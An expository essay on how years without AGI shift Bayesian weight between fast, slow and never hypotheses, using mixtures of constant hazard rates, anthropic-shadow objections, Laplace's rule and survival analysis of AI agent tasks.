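# How Years Without AGI Shift Weight Between Fast, Slow and Never Hypotheses

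## What does it mean to split an AGI forecast into fast, slow and never?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, by the usual account, at a Dartmouth meeting in 1956. An AGI forecast gives a probability to each date on which someone might first succeed. These forecasts are hard to make, largely because nobody knows how difficult the problem is. One way to quantify this uncertainty is to split the forecast into three hypotheses: AGI is easy and comes soon, AGI is hard and comes late, or AGI never comes. Each hypothesis gets a probability, and the overall forecast is the average of the three hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.

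The split matters because each year without AGI counts against the hypothesis that AGI is easy, so the forecast shifts even for someone who hears no other news. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. That last fact is non-arrival, the absence of AGI by a given date, considered separately from any evidence of progress towards it.

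### What counts as AGI

Forecasts that define AGI differently can give dates decades apart without contradicting each other. Davidson also requires that the software cost no more than a human doing the same work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, instead require it to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also cite a large survey of AI researchers. In 2023, its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires people to deploy the machines as well as build them, was 2116.

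In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to walk through the cloud, even though no single step will take them from outside to inside. The vagueness about where AGI begins does little harm when AGI is far away but more when it is close, as it roughly is in 2026.

Researchers dispute whether AGI is already here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the February 2026 issue of *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it is. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues had mistaken strong test scores for general intelligence. The reasoning below assumes that AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task, has not arrived.

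### Degrees of belief about one event

AGI either is easy or it isn't, and a 40% probability that it is easy describes how unsure the forecaster is about which. The 40% cannot be a frequency, because AGI will arrive once or not at all, and there is no collection of similar worlds in which to count how often it arrived within ten years. Davidson describes his own numbers as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", and the same reading applies here. If 40% of the light bulbs in a crate come from a bad batch, by contrast, that 40% is a fact about the crate that anyone could check by testing the bulbs. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so forecasters can use the same calculations as people who study bulbs.

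A prior probability is a degree of belief before considering some evidence, and a posterior probability is the degree of belief afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In an example from Davidson's report, one forecasting rule gave a 50% probability to there being no AGI by 2020, and another gave 25%. If the two rules start out equally credible, the absence of AGI in 2020 leaves them with posteriors of two-thirds and one-third. The evidence was twice as probable under the first rule as under the second, and that factor of two is the likelihood ratio.

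"Prior" here means before counting the years without AGI. A forecaster can still use other knowledge to set the starting probabilities, such as how long ambitious research projects usually take. Davidson warns against lowering the starting probability of an optimistic hypothesis because AGI has not appeared, then lowering it again for the same reason when applying Bayes' rule.

### Survival, hazard and mixture

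The remaining vocabulary comes from the statistics of lifetimes, where the event of interest is usually a death or a breakdown.

"Survival probability", written S(t), is the standard term for the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t. If a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, then S(10) = 0.7. S(t) starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall.

The hazard rate, or "yearly chance", is the chance that AGI arrives per unit of time, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Suppose S falls from 0.80 to 0.76 over some future year. Seen from today, the chance that AGI arrives in that year is 4%. For someone who reaches the start of that year without AGI, the chance is 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%. The hazard rate tracks this second figure. In continuous time, it is h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), the speed at which S is falling divided by its current value.

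A hazard rate that never changes is the simplest case. Ord uses it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), with radioactive decay as the familiar instance: an atom has the same chance of decaying at any moment, however long it has already lasted. Survival then falls exponentially, S(t) = e^(-λt), where λ is the hazard rate, and the half-life is about 0.69 / λ. With λ = 0.10 per year, S drops to one half in just under seven years. (A rate of 0.10 gives a chance of 9.5% over one full year, slightly less than 10%, because the rate applies only to the survival probability that remains as the year goes on.)

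A mixture is an average of several probability distributions, called its components, each weighted by the probability that it is the right one. If S(10) is 0.9 under one component and 0.3 under another, and each has a weight of 50%, then S(10) is 0.6 under the mixture. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that researchers who study lifetimes have long used mixtures whose components each have a constant hazard rate. Components can be hypotheses about difficulty, but they can also be forecasts from different people. Ord remarks that one could do a lot worse than to mix the published forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, three experts who disagree.

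Davidson runs his model with time measured in calendar years, in researcher-years and in the computing power that goes into AI, and his results depend on which measure he uses. Calendar years are enough to set up an example.

### The worked example

Take three components with constant hazard rates:

| Component | Yearly hazard rate | Prior weight | Half-life | Chance of AGI within 10 years, if this component is right |
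|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 40% | 7 years | 63% |
| Slow | 0.01 | 40% | 69 years | 9.5% |
| Never | 0 | 20% | none | 0% |

Weighting the three survival curves and adding them gives

S(t) = 0.4e^(-0.1t) + 0.4e^(-0.01t) + 0.2

Here t is the number of years since the forecaster set the weights, which don't yet take any of the waiting into account. The terms add up to 1 at t = 0 and 0.71 at t = 10, so this forecaster initially gives AGI a 29% chance of arriving within a decade.

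The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for 2026. They are round, and the gap between fast and slow is wide enough to make the effects visible. Real forecasts lie on both sides of them. Davidson measures difficulty by the first-trial probability, the chance that the first unit of effort would have produced AGI. With a year as the unit and 1956 as the start, he found values above 1/50 hard to justify, and the fast component is five times that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Spread evenly over the fourteen months or so that remained, that is a hazard rate of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 per year, several times the fast component's.

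### Why one average rate will not do

It is tempting to boil the components down to a single number. The weighted average of the hazard rates is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.044, and over the first year this works well. After that the two forecasts part company:

| Years from the start | Chance of AGI by then, single rate of 0.044 | Chance of AGI by then, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.2% |
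| 10 | 36% | 29% |
| 50 | 89% | 55% |
| 100 | 99% | 65% |

Under the single rate, the probability of AGI reaches 50% after about 16 years, compared with about 34 years under the mixture. The single rate also makes AGI nearly certain within a century, even though the forecaster began with a 20% belief that it would never come and a 40% belief in a hypothesis under which it often takes longer than that.

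The mistake is to use a single hazard rate of 0.044, which none of the components has. Doing so replaces uncertainty about which of three hypotheses is true with confidence in a fourth that the forecaster never believed. A mixture averages the survival curves, which gives a different result from averaging the rates and then drawing one curve. Because e^(-λt) is convex in λ, the average of the curves lies above the curve for the average rate at every t after zero. Uncertainty about the rate therefore always makes long waits more probable than they would be at the average rate.

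A single constant rate also gives the same yearly chance of AGI after fifty years without it as on the first day. That makes sense for an atom, whose decay rate physicists know, but little sense for a forecaster who began by wondering whether the problem was easy. In a mixture, the yearly chance does change. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026), a statistics paper about a different mixture, states that the hazard rate of the whole is an average of the components' hazard rates, weighted by how probable each component is given survival so far. In this forecast, those weights start at 40, 40 and 20 percent and change as years pass without AGI.

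We are uncertain enough about how hard AGI is to build to justify splitting the forecast this way. Davidson's preferred first-trial probabilities range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and he calls the methods he used to narrow them down highly subjective. He reaches his overall estimate by weighting several rules with different inputs, and he gives some weight to AGI being impossible.

### Why "never" leaves the total below 1

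Without a "never" component, a mixture of fast and slow implies that AGI arrives eventually. The slow component may take centuries, but its survival curve still falls towards zero, so the probabilities for all future years add up to 1. Davidson's other rules have the same property as long as the effort going into AI grows without limit. He therefore added the possibility that AGI is impossible separately, with an initial weight of 10% or 20%.

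In the worked example, S(t) falls towards 0.2 and levels off. The probability that AGI arrives in the first year is 4.2%, and the probabilities for all years add up to 80%. The remaining 20% is the probability that AGI never arrives, either because it is impossible or because nobody ever builds it. Medical statisticians see the same shape in diseases from which some patients recover permanently, where the share of patients without a relapse levels off above zero.

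As a result, some common ways of summarising a forecast don't work. The mean waiting time is infinite, because "never" has a fifth of the probability. The median is still finite, at the 34 years given above, but only because "never" has less than half the probability. Forecasters often report an 80% interval, from the date by which they think AGI is 10% likely to the date by which they think it is 90% likely. Anyone who puts 20% on "never" can't give the second date, because their probability of AGI can't exceed 80% by any date.

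## How much does each year without AGI move the weights?

To apply Bayes' rule to a year without AGI, the forecaster multiplies each weight by its component's survival probability for that year, then rescales. In the first year of the worked example this gives:

| Component | Prior weight | Chance of no AGI in year 1 | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.905 | 0.362 | 37.8% |
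| Slow | 0.40 | 0.990 | 0.396 | 41.3% |
| Never | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 20.9% |

The products add up to 0.958. This is S(1), the probability the forecaster assigned, before the year began, to the year passing without AGI. Dividing each product by 0.958 gives the posterior weights.

For a wait of t years, a component with hazard rate λ and prior weight w(0) ends up with the weight

w(t) = w(0)e^(-λt) / S(t)

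where S(t) is the survival probability of the whole mixture. It makes no difference whether the forecaster updates every year or once at the end.

| Years without AGI | Fast | Slow | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 21% | 51% | 28% |
| 20 | 9% | 56% | 34% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 54% | 45% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

The fast component loses about two percentage points of weight in the first year without AGI and 19 over the first decade. After 50 years the forecaster gives it almost no weight. Meanwhile the never component's weight more than doubles, although nobody has found a reason why AGI should be impossible. It grows only because years without AGI are certain under that component and not under the other two.

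A forecaster who keeps the weights at 40, 40 and 20 as years pass without AGI contradicts their original forecast, which gave a 58% chance of twenty such years. If they still hold those weights at year ten, they give each decade a 71% chance of passing without AGI, so two such decades in a row have a 50% chance. Davidson argues that anyone who spreads weight over several forecasting rules has to update it, because otherwise their predictions will be inconsistent. He also updates through the future years he forecasts, since the chance of AGI arriving in 2090 depends on what he would believe if it hadn't arrived by 2089.

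### Which components gain

In continuous time, the update becomes a rate of change. Taking the logarithm of the formula for w(t) gives

ln w(t) = ln w(0) − λt − ln S(t)

The slope of −ln S(t) is −S′(t) / S(t), which is the mixture's hazard rate h. Differentiating therefore gives (dw/dt) / w = h − λ, or

dw/dt = w(h − λ)

A component gains weight while its hazard rate is below the mixture's and loses weight while it is above. At the start of the worked example, the mixture's hazard rate h is 0.044, so the fast component's weight changes by 0.40 × (0.044 − 0.10) = −0.022 per year, the slow component's by 0.40 × (0.044 − 0.01) = +0.014 and the never component's by 0.20 × 0.044 = +0.009. Apart from rounding, these changes add up to zero because weight only moves between components.

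The fast component always loses weight because it has the highest hazard rate in the mixture, while the never component always gains weight because its rate is zero. The slow component gains weight as long as the mixture's hazard rate, h, is above 0.01, but h falls as the fast component loses weight. It reaches 0.01 when the never component has nine times the weight of the fast one. The ratio of fast to never starts at 2 and is multiplied by e^(-0.1t) after t years, so this happens when e^(0.1t) = 18, or after about 29 years. The slow component's weight then peaks at 57% and declines, and the never component overtakes it in year 70.

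By year 29, the fast hypothesis has only 4% of the weight left to lose. The rest is split between the slow hypothesis, which gives AGI a 1% chance each year, and the never hypothesis, which gives it 0%. Each further year without AGI slightly favours the never hypothesis, even though the slow hypothesis also predicted a long wait.

### What a single year is worth

The odds of fast against slow start at 1 to 1 and fall to e^(-0.09t) to 1 after t years without AGI, where 0.09 is the difference between the two hazard rates. Each such year multiplies the odds by 0.914, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.09 in favour of slow. This is weak evidence, and the odds take nearly eight years to halve.

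Now suppose the fast component has a hazard rate of 0.70 instead of 0.10, with everything else the same:

| Fast hazard rate | Chance of AGI within a year, if fast is right | Likelihood ratio for slow after one year | Fast weight after one year | Fast weight after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 38% | 34% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 1.99 | 25% | 8% |

The odds depend on the difference in rates multiplied by the length of the wait, so one year counts against a rate of 0.70 about as much as nearly eight years count against a rate of 0.10. Another year without AGI therefore has no fixed value as evidence. It counts heavily against a forecast that AGI will probably arrive in 2027 and hardly at all against a forecast of 2080.

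If two hypotheses both imply a long wait for AGI, even decades without it barely change their relative weights. In Davidson's example, first-trial probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/10,000 start with equal weight in 1956. By 2020, the weights have moved only to 49% and 51%.

Waiting can only reduce the weight on the fast component, but this is no reason to reduce it in advance, because the forecaster doesn't know that the wait will continue. In the first year of the worked example, there is a 4.2% chance that AGI arrives, which would raise the weight on fast from 40% to 90.5%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the weight falls to 37.8%. The likely small decrease and the unlikely large increase cancel on average, so the expected weight is 0.958 × 37.8% + 0.042 × 90.5%, which is still 40%.

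### The same equation in economics

Economists have studied this pattern of slow discouragement and sudden discovery in models of experimentation. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) analyse players who divide their effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that is either good or bad. Breakthroughs come at random, at a constant rate λ per unit of effort, if the risky option is good, and never if it is bad. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, and "exponential" refers to the distribution of the waiting time for a breakthrough.) One of their examples is oil companies exploring a new site that may be rich or barren.

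Let p be the players' belief that the risky option is good and K the total effort they put into it. Over a short time dt, the chance of no breakthrough is 1 − Kλdt if the option is good and 1 if it is bad. Bayes' rule then gives

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt

for as long as nothing happens. After the first breakthrough p jumps to 1, because a bad option can't produce one.

This is the rate equation for a mixture with only two components, fast and never. Only the fast component contributes to the mixture's hazard rate, so h = pλ. Substituting this into w(h − λ), with w = p, gives −λp(1 − p), the same expression with K = 1. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so waiting changes people's beliefs fastest when they are most undecided. With λ = 0.10, a belief of 50% falls at a rate of 2.5 percentage points a year, whereas beliefs of 90% and 10% both fall at 0.9 points a year.

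Doubling the effort, K, doubles how fast the players lose confidence when there are no results, and with no effort their belief doesn't change. The oil companies learn nothing about a site where nobody drills, and we would likewise learn little about how hard AGI is from years in which nobody tried to build it. Keller and colleagues also show that cooperating players stop for good once p falls below a certain level. Sometimes they will have given up on a good option, and they can't find out afterward because K is zero. Keller and colleagues note that belief revisions have the same structure in an earlier model of a patent race, in which firms compete to make an invention that may not be feasible.

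Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends*, model time in discrete steps. Their agent chooses between a stable job and a long-shot ambition that yields no reward until some unknown date. The agent's prior assigns a probability to each date from 1 to T and to "never". After each failed step, the agent rules out the date that has just passed and divides each remaining probability, including that of "never", by 1 minus the probability that date had.

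Suppose each of the next eight years has a 10% probability of being the year AGI arrives, and "never" has 20%. After one year without AGI, the seven remaining years have 11% each and "never" has 22%. After four, the remaining years have 17% each and "never" has 33%. After seven, the last year has 33% and "never" has 67%. If the eighth year also passes without AGI, "never" has 100%.

The final jump to certainty comes from the prior, which allowed for no dates after the eighth year. A slow component with a constant hazard rate always leaves some probability on later dates, so the never component in the worked example approaches 100% without reaching it. Otherwise the two methods agree. Converting the mixture into a list of dates, with 4.2% on the first year, and striking out each date as it passes gives the same forecast for the remaining years. However, the list doesn't show how much of each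 year's probability came from the fast component and how much from the slow one.

How soon the agent gives up depends on the prior as well as the evidence. Blum and colleagues gave their agent a bell-shaped prior centred on step 25 and found that the wider they made it, the longer the agent kept trying. Two people with different priors can therefore see the same run of failures and reasonably give up at different times.

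### If AGI would leave no survivors

One objection to all of this is that it treats non-arrival as an ordinary observation, which it might not be. Suppose AGI would kill everyone soon after it arrived. Then anyone who checked would find that nobody had built it yet, whether it was easy or hard to build, so they would seem to learn nothing from this. On that view, the weights should stay at 40, 40 and 20 however long the wait.

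The argument comes from the study of natural disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimating the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from past frequencies systematically underestimates it, because the worst cases leave no observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have lived to see. For events certain to cause extinction, they concluded that we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

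A standard counterexample is a firing squad in which ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. If each was trying to hit and normally does so nine times out of ten, the chance of this was one in ten billion. The prisoner is surely right to conclude that they meant to miss, even though a prisoner who had been hit could not have observed it. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) defends this kind of inference against the philosopher Elliott Sober, and traces the opposing view to a confusion about which facts to treat as background. The prisoner's survival needs explaining, and it was far more probable if the marksmen intended to miss. Treating survival as background discards this evidence, because if the prisoner is alive, the marksmen certainly missed, whatever they intended.

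The same mistake is easy to make with deadly AGI. If a forecaster takes it as given that people are alive in year ten, then deadly AGI certainly hasn't arrived under any of the three components, and the likelihood ratio is 1. But survival is itself evidence, because people had a 37% chance of reaching year ten under the fast component and a 90% chance under the slow one (ignoring other ways to die out). These are the same as the probabilities of non-arrival, so the weights move exactly as in the table.

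Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, develops the reply in more detail and explains why the objection is attractive. The objection resembles a familiar story in which Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, which gives her no evidence about whether there are small fish in the pond. Thomas points out that this depends on where the net came from. If Sarah knows that someone designed it to catch every fish in that particular pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that fact alone can't settle what she should believe. The answer depends on whether what limited her observations is connected to what she wants to know. Our survival is plainly connected to how often deadly events happen.

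Thomas's main argument compares two people. Jack lives on Earth after many generations in which a supervolcano could have erupted. In the extreme version, any eruption would have ended life there. Jill lives on Mars, which faces no such danger, and knows Earth's history as well as Jack does. She could have seen a dead Earth, so nobody should object when she concludes that eruptions are rare. Jack could not have seen one, but he and Jill can share everything they know about the volcano, the history of both planets and the existence of both Jack and Jill. Jack's only remaining evidence is "I am Jack", which, given what they share, is equally likely at every eruption rate. He should therefore believe what Jill believes. The argument applies to AGI if we imagine Jill somewhere that a deadly AGI couldn't reach.

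A subtler version of the objection applies to events that people sometimes survive. Ćirković and colleagues consider an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in each period and that life survives one time in ten. Survivors should then expect to find eruptions in only one period out of eleven, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they see. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but says it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Surviving for a long time is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels the correction. For AGI, the correction would make little difference anyway, because nobody has observed an arrival and multiplying a rate of zero leaves it at zero.

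I find the reply convincing on the central point, but it doesn't remove every difficulty.

Thomas's argument assumes that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to known chances, a premise Thomas expects to be controversial. Some philosophers would instead start with a person who doesn't yet know which of all the people in history they are. Learning which one you are then favours histories with fewer people, as in the "doomsday argument". This favours an early, deadly AGI, because fewer people would ever live.

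Suppose the world lasts at most three years, with one person living in each year, and a deadly AGI has either a 50% or a 10% chance of arriving at the end of each year. The two hypotheses start out equally credible. Ordinary updating lowers the probability of the 50% hypothesis from 50% in year one to 36% in year two. The self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more people, gives the same figures. The rival self-sampling assumption, which treats you as a random pick from everyone who ever lives in your world, gives 63% in year one and 40% in year two.

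The two rules imply different levels of worry for the person in year one, but under both, a year of survival counts against the more dangerous hypothesis. Keeping the probability at 50% in year two would require a rule that fixes the year first and then ignores how likely anyone was to survive that long under each hypothesis. The reply therefore refutes the claim that non-arrival is no evidence when AGI is deadly. It does not settle what prior weight the fast component should have had.

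## Why does the yearly chance of AGI fall when nothing in the world has slowed?

In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in *Technometrics* in 2000), Frank Proschan studied failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft. When he pooled the fleet's data, the failure rate seemed to fall over time. The longer a system had run since its last failure, the less likely it was to fail in the next hour, as if the equipment improved with use. But each aircraft on its own had a constant failure rate, and the rates differed from one aircraft to another.

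Suppose one aircraft fails every 50 hours on average and another every 200, and each contributes half of the pooled intervals between failures. At the start of an interval, the pooled failure rate is 1.25% per hour. Only 18% of the intervals that last at least 100 hours come from the less reliable aircraft, so by then the pooled rate is 0.77%. At 200 hours it is 0.57%. The pooled rate falls because the longer intervals come mostly from the more reliable aircraft, even though neither aircraft has improved.

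The yearly chance of AGI in the worked example falls for the same reason. Each component's hazard rate stays constant, and only the weights change.

### The fall equals the variance

Proschan's explanation rests on a general theorem: if every component of a mixture has a constant or falling hazard rate, then the mixture's hazard rate can't rise. For constant rates, the proof combines two earlier results, h = Σwλ and dw/dt = w(h − λ):

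dh/dt = Σλw(h − λ) = h² − Σwλ² = −Var(λ)

Here Var(λ) is the variance of the component rates under the current weights, or their average squared distance from h. A variance is never negative, so h never rises, and it stays level only if the forecaster is certain of the rate.

At the start of the worked example, the average squared rate is 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.01² = 0.00404. Subtracting 0.044² leaves a variance of 0.0021, so the yearly chance initially falls by 0.21 percentage points a year:

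| Years without AGI | Yearly chance | Part from fast | Part from slow | Speed of fall (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4.2% | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 70 | 0.5% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

Nearly all of the fall comes from the fast component, whose contribution shrinks from 4.0 points to almost nothing. By year 50 the forecaster is nearly sure that AGI isn't easy, so another year without AGI barely changes their beliefs or the yearly chance.

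Someone who starts more confident can see a slower fall at first. If one component has rate a and weight w, and the other has rate zero, the variance is w(1 − w)a². *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* gives the same expression for the initial fall in its mixture. As with Keller and colleagues' players, the change is fastest at even odds. A forecaster who starts with 90% on fast and 10% on never therefore sees the yearly chance fall faster and faster for about 22 years.

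Engineers have a practical use for this variance. Some manufacturers run new electronic components for a while before selling them, so that the weak ones fail in the factory. This helps only if the components differ in quality. *To Burn-In, or Not to Burn-In* (Suhir, 2019) proposes using the initial slope of the failure rate to decide whether a trial run is worthwhile, and shows that this slope is in effect the variance of the components' failure rates.

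If the component rates themselves change, the formula gains a term: dh/dt is the average slope of the component rates minus their variance. When every component's rate is level or falling, neither part can push h up, which proves the theorem for those cases too. (Components whose rates rise quickly enough can outweigh the variance.)

*When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026) gives a proof that doesn't require differentiating the rates and covers a continuous range of components. A hazard rate falls exactly when the logarithm of the survival curve is convex, because the slope of that logarithm is minus the hazard rate. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, implies that if several survival curves have convex logarithms, their average does too.

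Reliability engineers used to describe this result as a paradox. If an item has a constant failure rate, its age doesn't help you predict how much longer it will last. Yet *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox* (Barlow, 1985) states that for any prior over that constant rate, the predicted failure rate decreases the longer the item survives. *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox* (Rodrigues and Wechsler, 1993) gives a simpler version in discrete time. The two facts are compatible because the item's failure rate stays constant while the forecaster's estimate of it falls. At year 50 of the worked example, the forecaster gives AGI a yearly chance of 0.6%, but thinks the true rate is probably either 1% or zero.

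### How low the yearly chance can go

After a long enough wait, nearly all the weight is on the component with the lowest hazard rate, so the mixture's rate approaches that component's rate. *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) describes this as convergence to the failure rate of "the strongest population", because the weaker populations die out first.

In the worked example the lowest rate is zero, so the yearly chance of AGI falls toward zero. After year 50 the forecaster is mostly deciding between the slow and never hypotheses, so the chance falls gradually and is still about 0.2% in year 200.

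Without the never hypothesis, the yearly chance of AGI eventually stops falling. If fast and slow start with 50% each, the chance begins at 5.5%, falls to 2.3% by year 20 and 1.1% by year 50, and then levels off at 1%. The forecast that includes never looks similar for decades, and differs mainly in that its yearly chance keeps falling.

### A continuous range of difficulty

Using three components is a simplification, since someone unsure how hard AGI is would more naturally spread their belief over every possible hazard rate. A gamma distribution can represent this belief while keeping the algebra short. It gives each rate λ a probability density proportional to λ^(a-1)e^(-bλ), where the forecaster chooses the positive numbers a and b. Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b².

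Averaging e^(-λt) over this distribution gives

S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a

and so the hazard rate is

h(t) = a / (b + t)

After t years without AGI, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by e^(-λt), which gives another gamma distribution with b + t in place of b. *Bayesians Learn While Waiting* (Jewell, 1978) uses this method for insurance and equipment testing, where many observations are incomplete because the policyholder is still alive or the machine is still running. An arrival would raise a by 1, whereas a year without one raises only b, so the prior works roughly like b years of earlier observation containing a arrivals. After t years, the variance of λ is a / (b + t)², which is also the rate at which h falls, as the variance formula requires.

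A gamma prior with a = 0.92 and b = 20.9 has the same mean and variance as the three components in the worked example. A third option is a uniform prior, under which every rate from zero to 0.088 is equally credible. All three start with a yearly chance of 4.4%:

| Years without AGI | Three components | Gamma | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
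| 50 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The forecasts start with the same yearly chance, and the first two initially fall at the same speed, but by year 70 the highest yearly chance is almost three times the lowest. They diverge because their priors give different weight to very low rates. Finkelstein and Esaulova prove that, for a continuous prior that extends down to zero, the hazard rate after a long wait depends only on the prior's shape near zero. If the density there is proportional to λ^c, the rate approaches (c + 1)/t. After a very long wait, the yearly chance therefore depends on how much credence the forecaster initially gave to AGI being extremely hard, and not on beliefs about how soon an easy AGI would come.

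For the uniform prior, c is zero and the rate approaches 1/t. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses this case to explain why some things that have lasted a long time can be expected to last longer still. At that rate, there is a 50% chance that the wait will at least double, so a forecaster who has waited 70 years for AGI should expect a median further wait of about 70 years. Ord stresses that nothing has to become more durable for this to happen, because the "change is in the observer."

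The gamma and uniform priors have no "never" component, but they still allow very long waits. When *a* is below 1, the mean waiting time under the gamma prior is infinite.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The discrete relative of these formulas is about two centuries old. Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted the probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen on each of the n days so far. The observed frequency of failures is 0/n, but a probability of exactly zero seems overconfident. Laplace compared the problem to an urn with an unknown proportion of black balls. Someone draws a ball n times, putting it back each time, and it is always white. If every proportion p from 0 to 1 was equally credible at the start, the chance of n white balls in a row is the average of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n white balls followed by a black one is the average of p(1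 − p)^n, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next ball is black:

1 / (n + 2)

This has the same form as a / (b + t), with a = 1 and b = 2. The chance of drawing black falls with every white ball drawn, even though the balls in the urn never change.

If each draw stands for a year of AI research and a black ball for AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance of AGI in the next year after ten years without it, and 1/72, or 1.4%, after seventy. It also gives a 50% chance for the first year, which is hard to defend. Splitting time into months makes this worse, raising the chance of AGI within the first year to 12/13. After seventy years, though, both versions give about 1.4% for the next year, because by then the data outweigh the prior. Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but starts from a much lower first-trial probability.

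### Learning or a real slowdown?

So far, the yearly chance has fallen only because of learning. It could also fall because research really was slowing down. Suppose everyone knows exactly how hard AGI is, but funding dwindles so that the true yearly chance falls from 4.4% to 2.6% after ten years and 1.5% after twenty, matching the worked example throughout. The survival curve, S(t) = exp(−∫h), depends only on the hazard rate h at each time, so the curve and the probability of each arrival date are the same in both cases. The chance that AGI never arrives is also still 20%, but now because the money runs out.

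This means that the date on which AGI arrives can't favour either explanation, and neither can the fact that it hasn't arrived yet.

Demographers meet the same problem. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of people released from prison, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each person may gradually settle down, or there may be two groups, the "reformed" and the "incorrigible", each with a constant risk. In the paper's illustration, the risk is 1% for the reformed and 6% for the incorrigible, who start as 80% of the population. The overall rate starts at 5% and falls to about 2.2% after 50 units of time and 1.4% after 75, although nobody's risk has changed.

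Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to bad decisions. Vaupel and Yashin imagine a clinical trial of a treatment that lowers the death rate of frail patients by a constant amount and does nothing for robust ones. As frail patients die, both the treated and untreated groups come to consist mostly of robust patients, and the measured benefit shrinks towards zero. The treatment still works just as well for the surviving frail patients, but a naive experimenter would conclude that it wears off.

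Proschan could separate the two explanations because each aircraft had failed several times. Economists can sometimes do the same for unemployment. Someone who has been unemployed for a year is less likely to find work next month than someone who has just lost a job, either because long unemployment hurts their prospects or because the most employable people find jobs first. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) credits Heckman and Singer, among others, with showing how observed differences between people can help separate these effects, and later work with using repeated spells of unemployment to do so. AGI arrives at most once, so it offers no such data.

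Forecasters can still check directly for a slowdown by tracking the number of researchers, spending and computing power. If all of these are steady or growing, falling effort can't be why the yearly chance is lower. However, someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived doesn't have this additional evidence.

### The same confusion in tests of AI agents

Researchers recently ran into this problem while studying AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. The research organisation METR measures how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, defining length as the time a skilled human needs. Survival analysis fits these results surprisingly well. An agent "survives" until it makes a mistake that ruins the task, and the hazard rate is the chance of such a mistake per minute of human working time.

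Toby Ord first proposed that this hazard rate was constant for each agent. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k). The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* as evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

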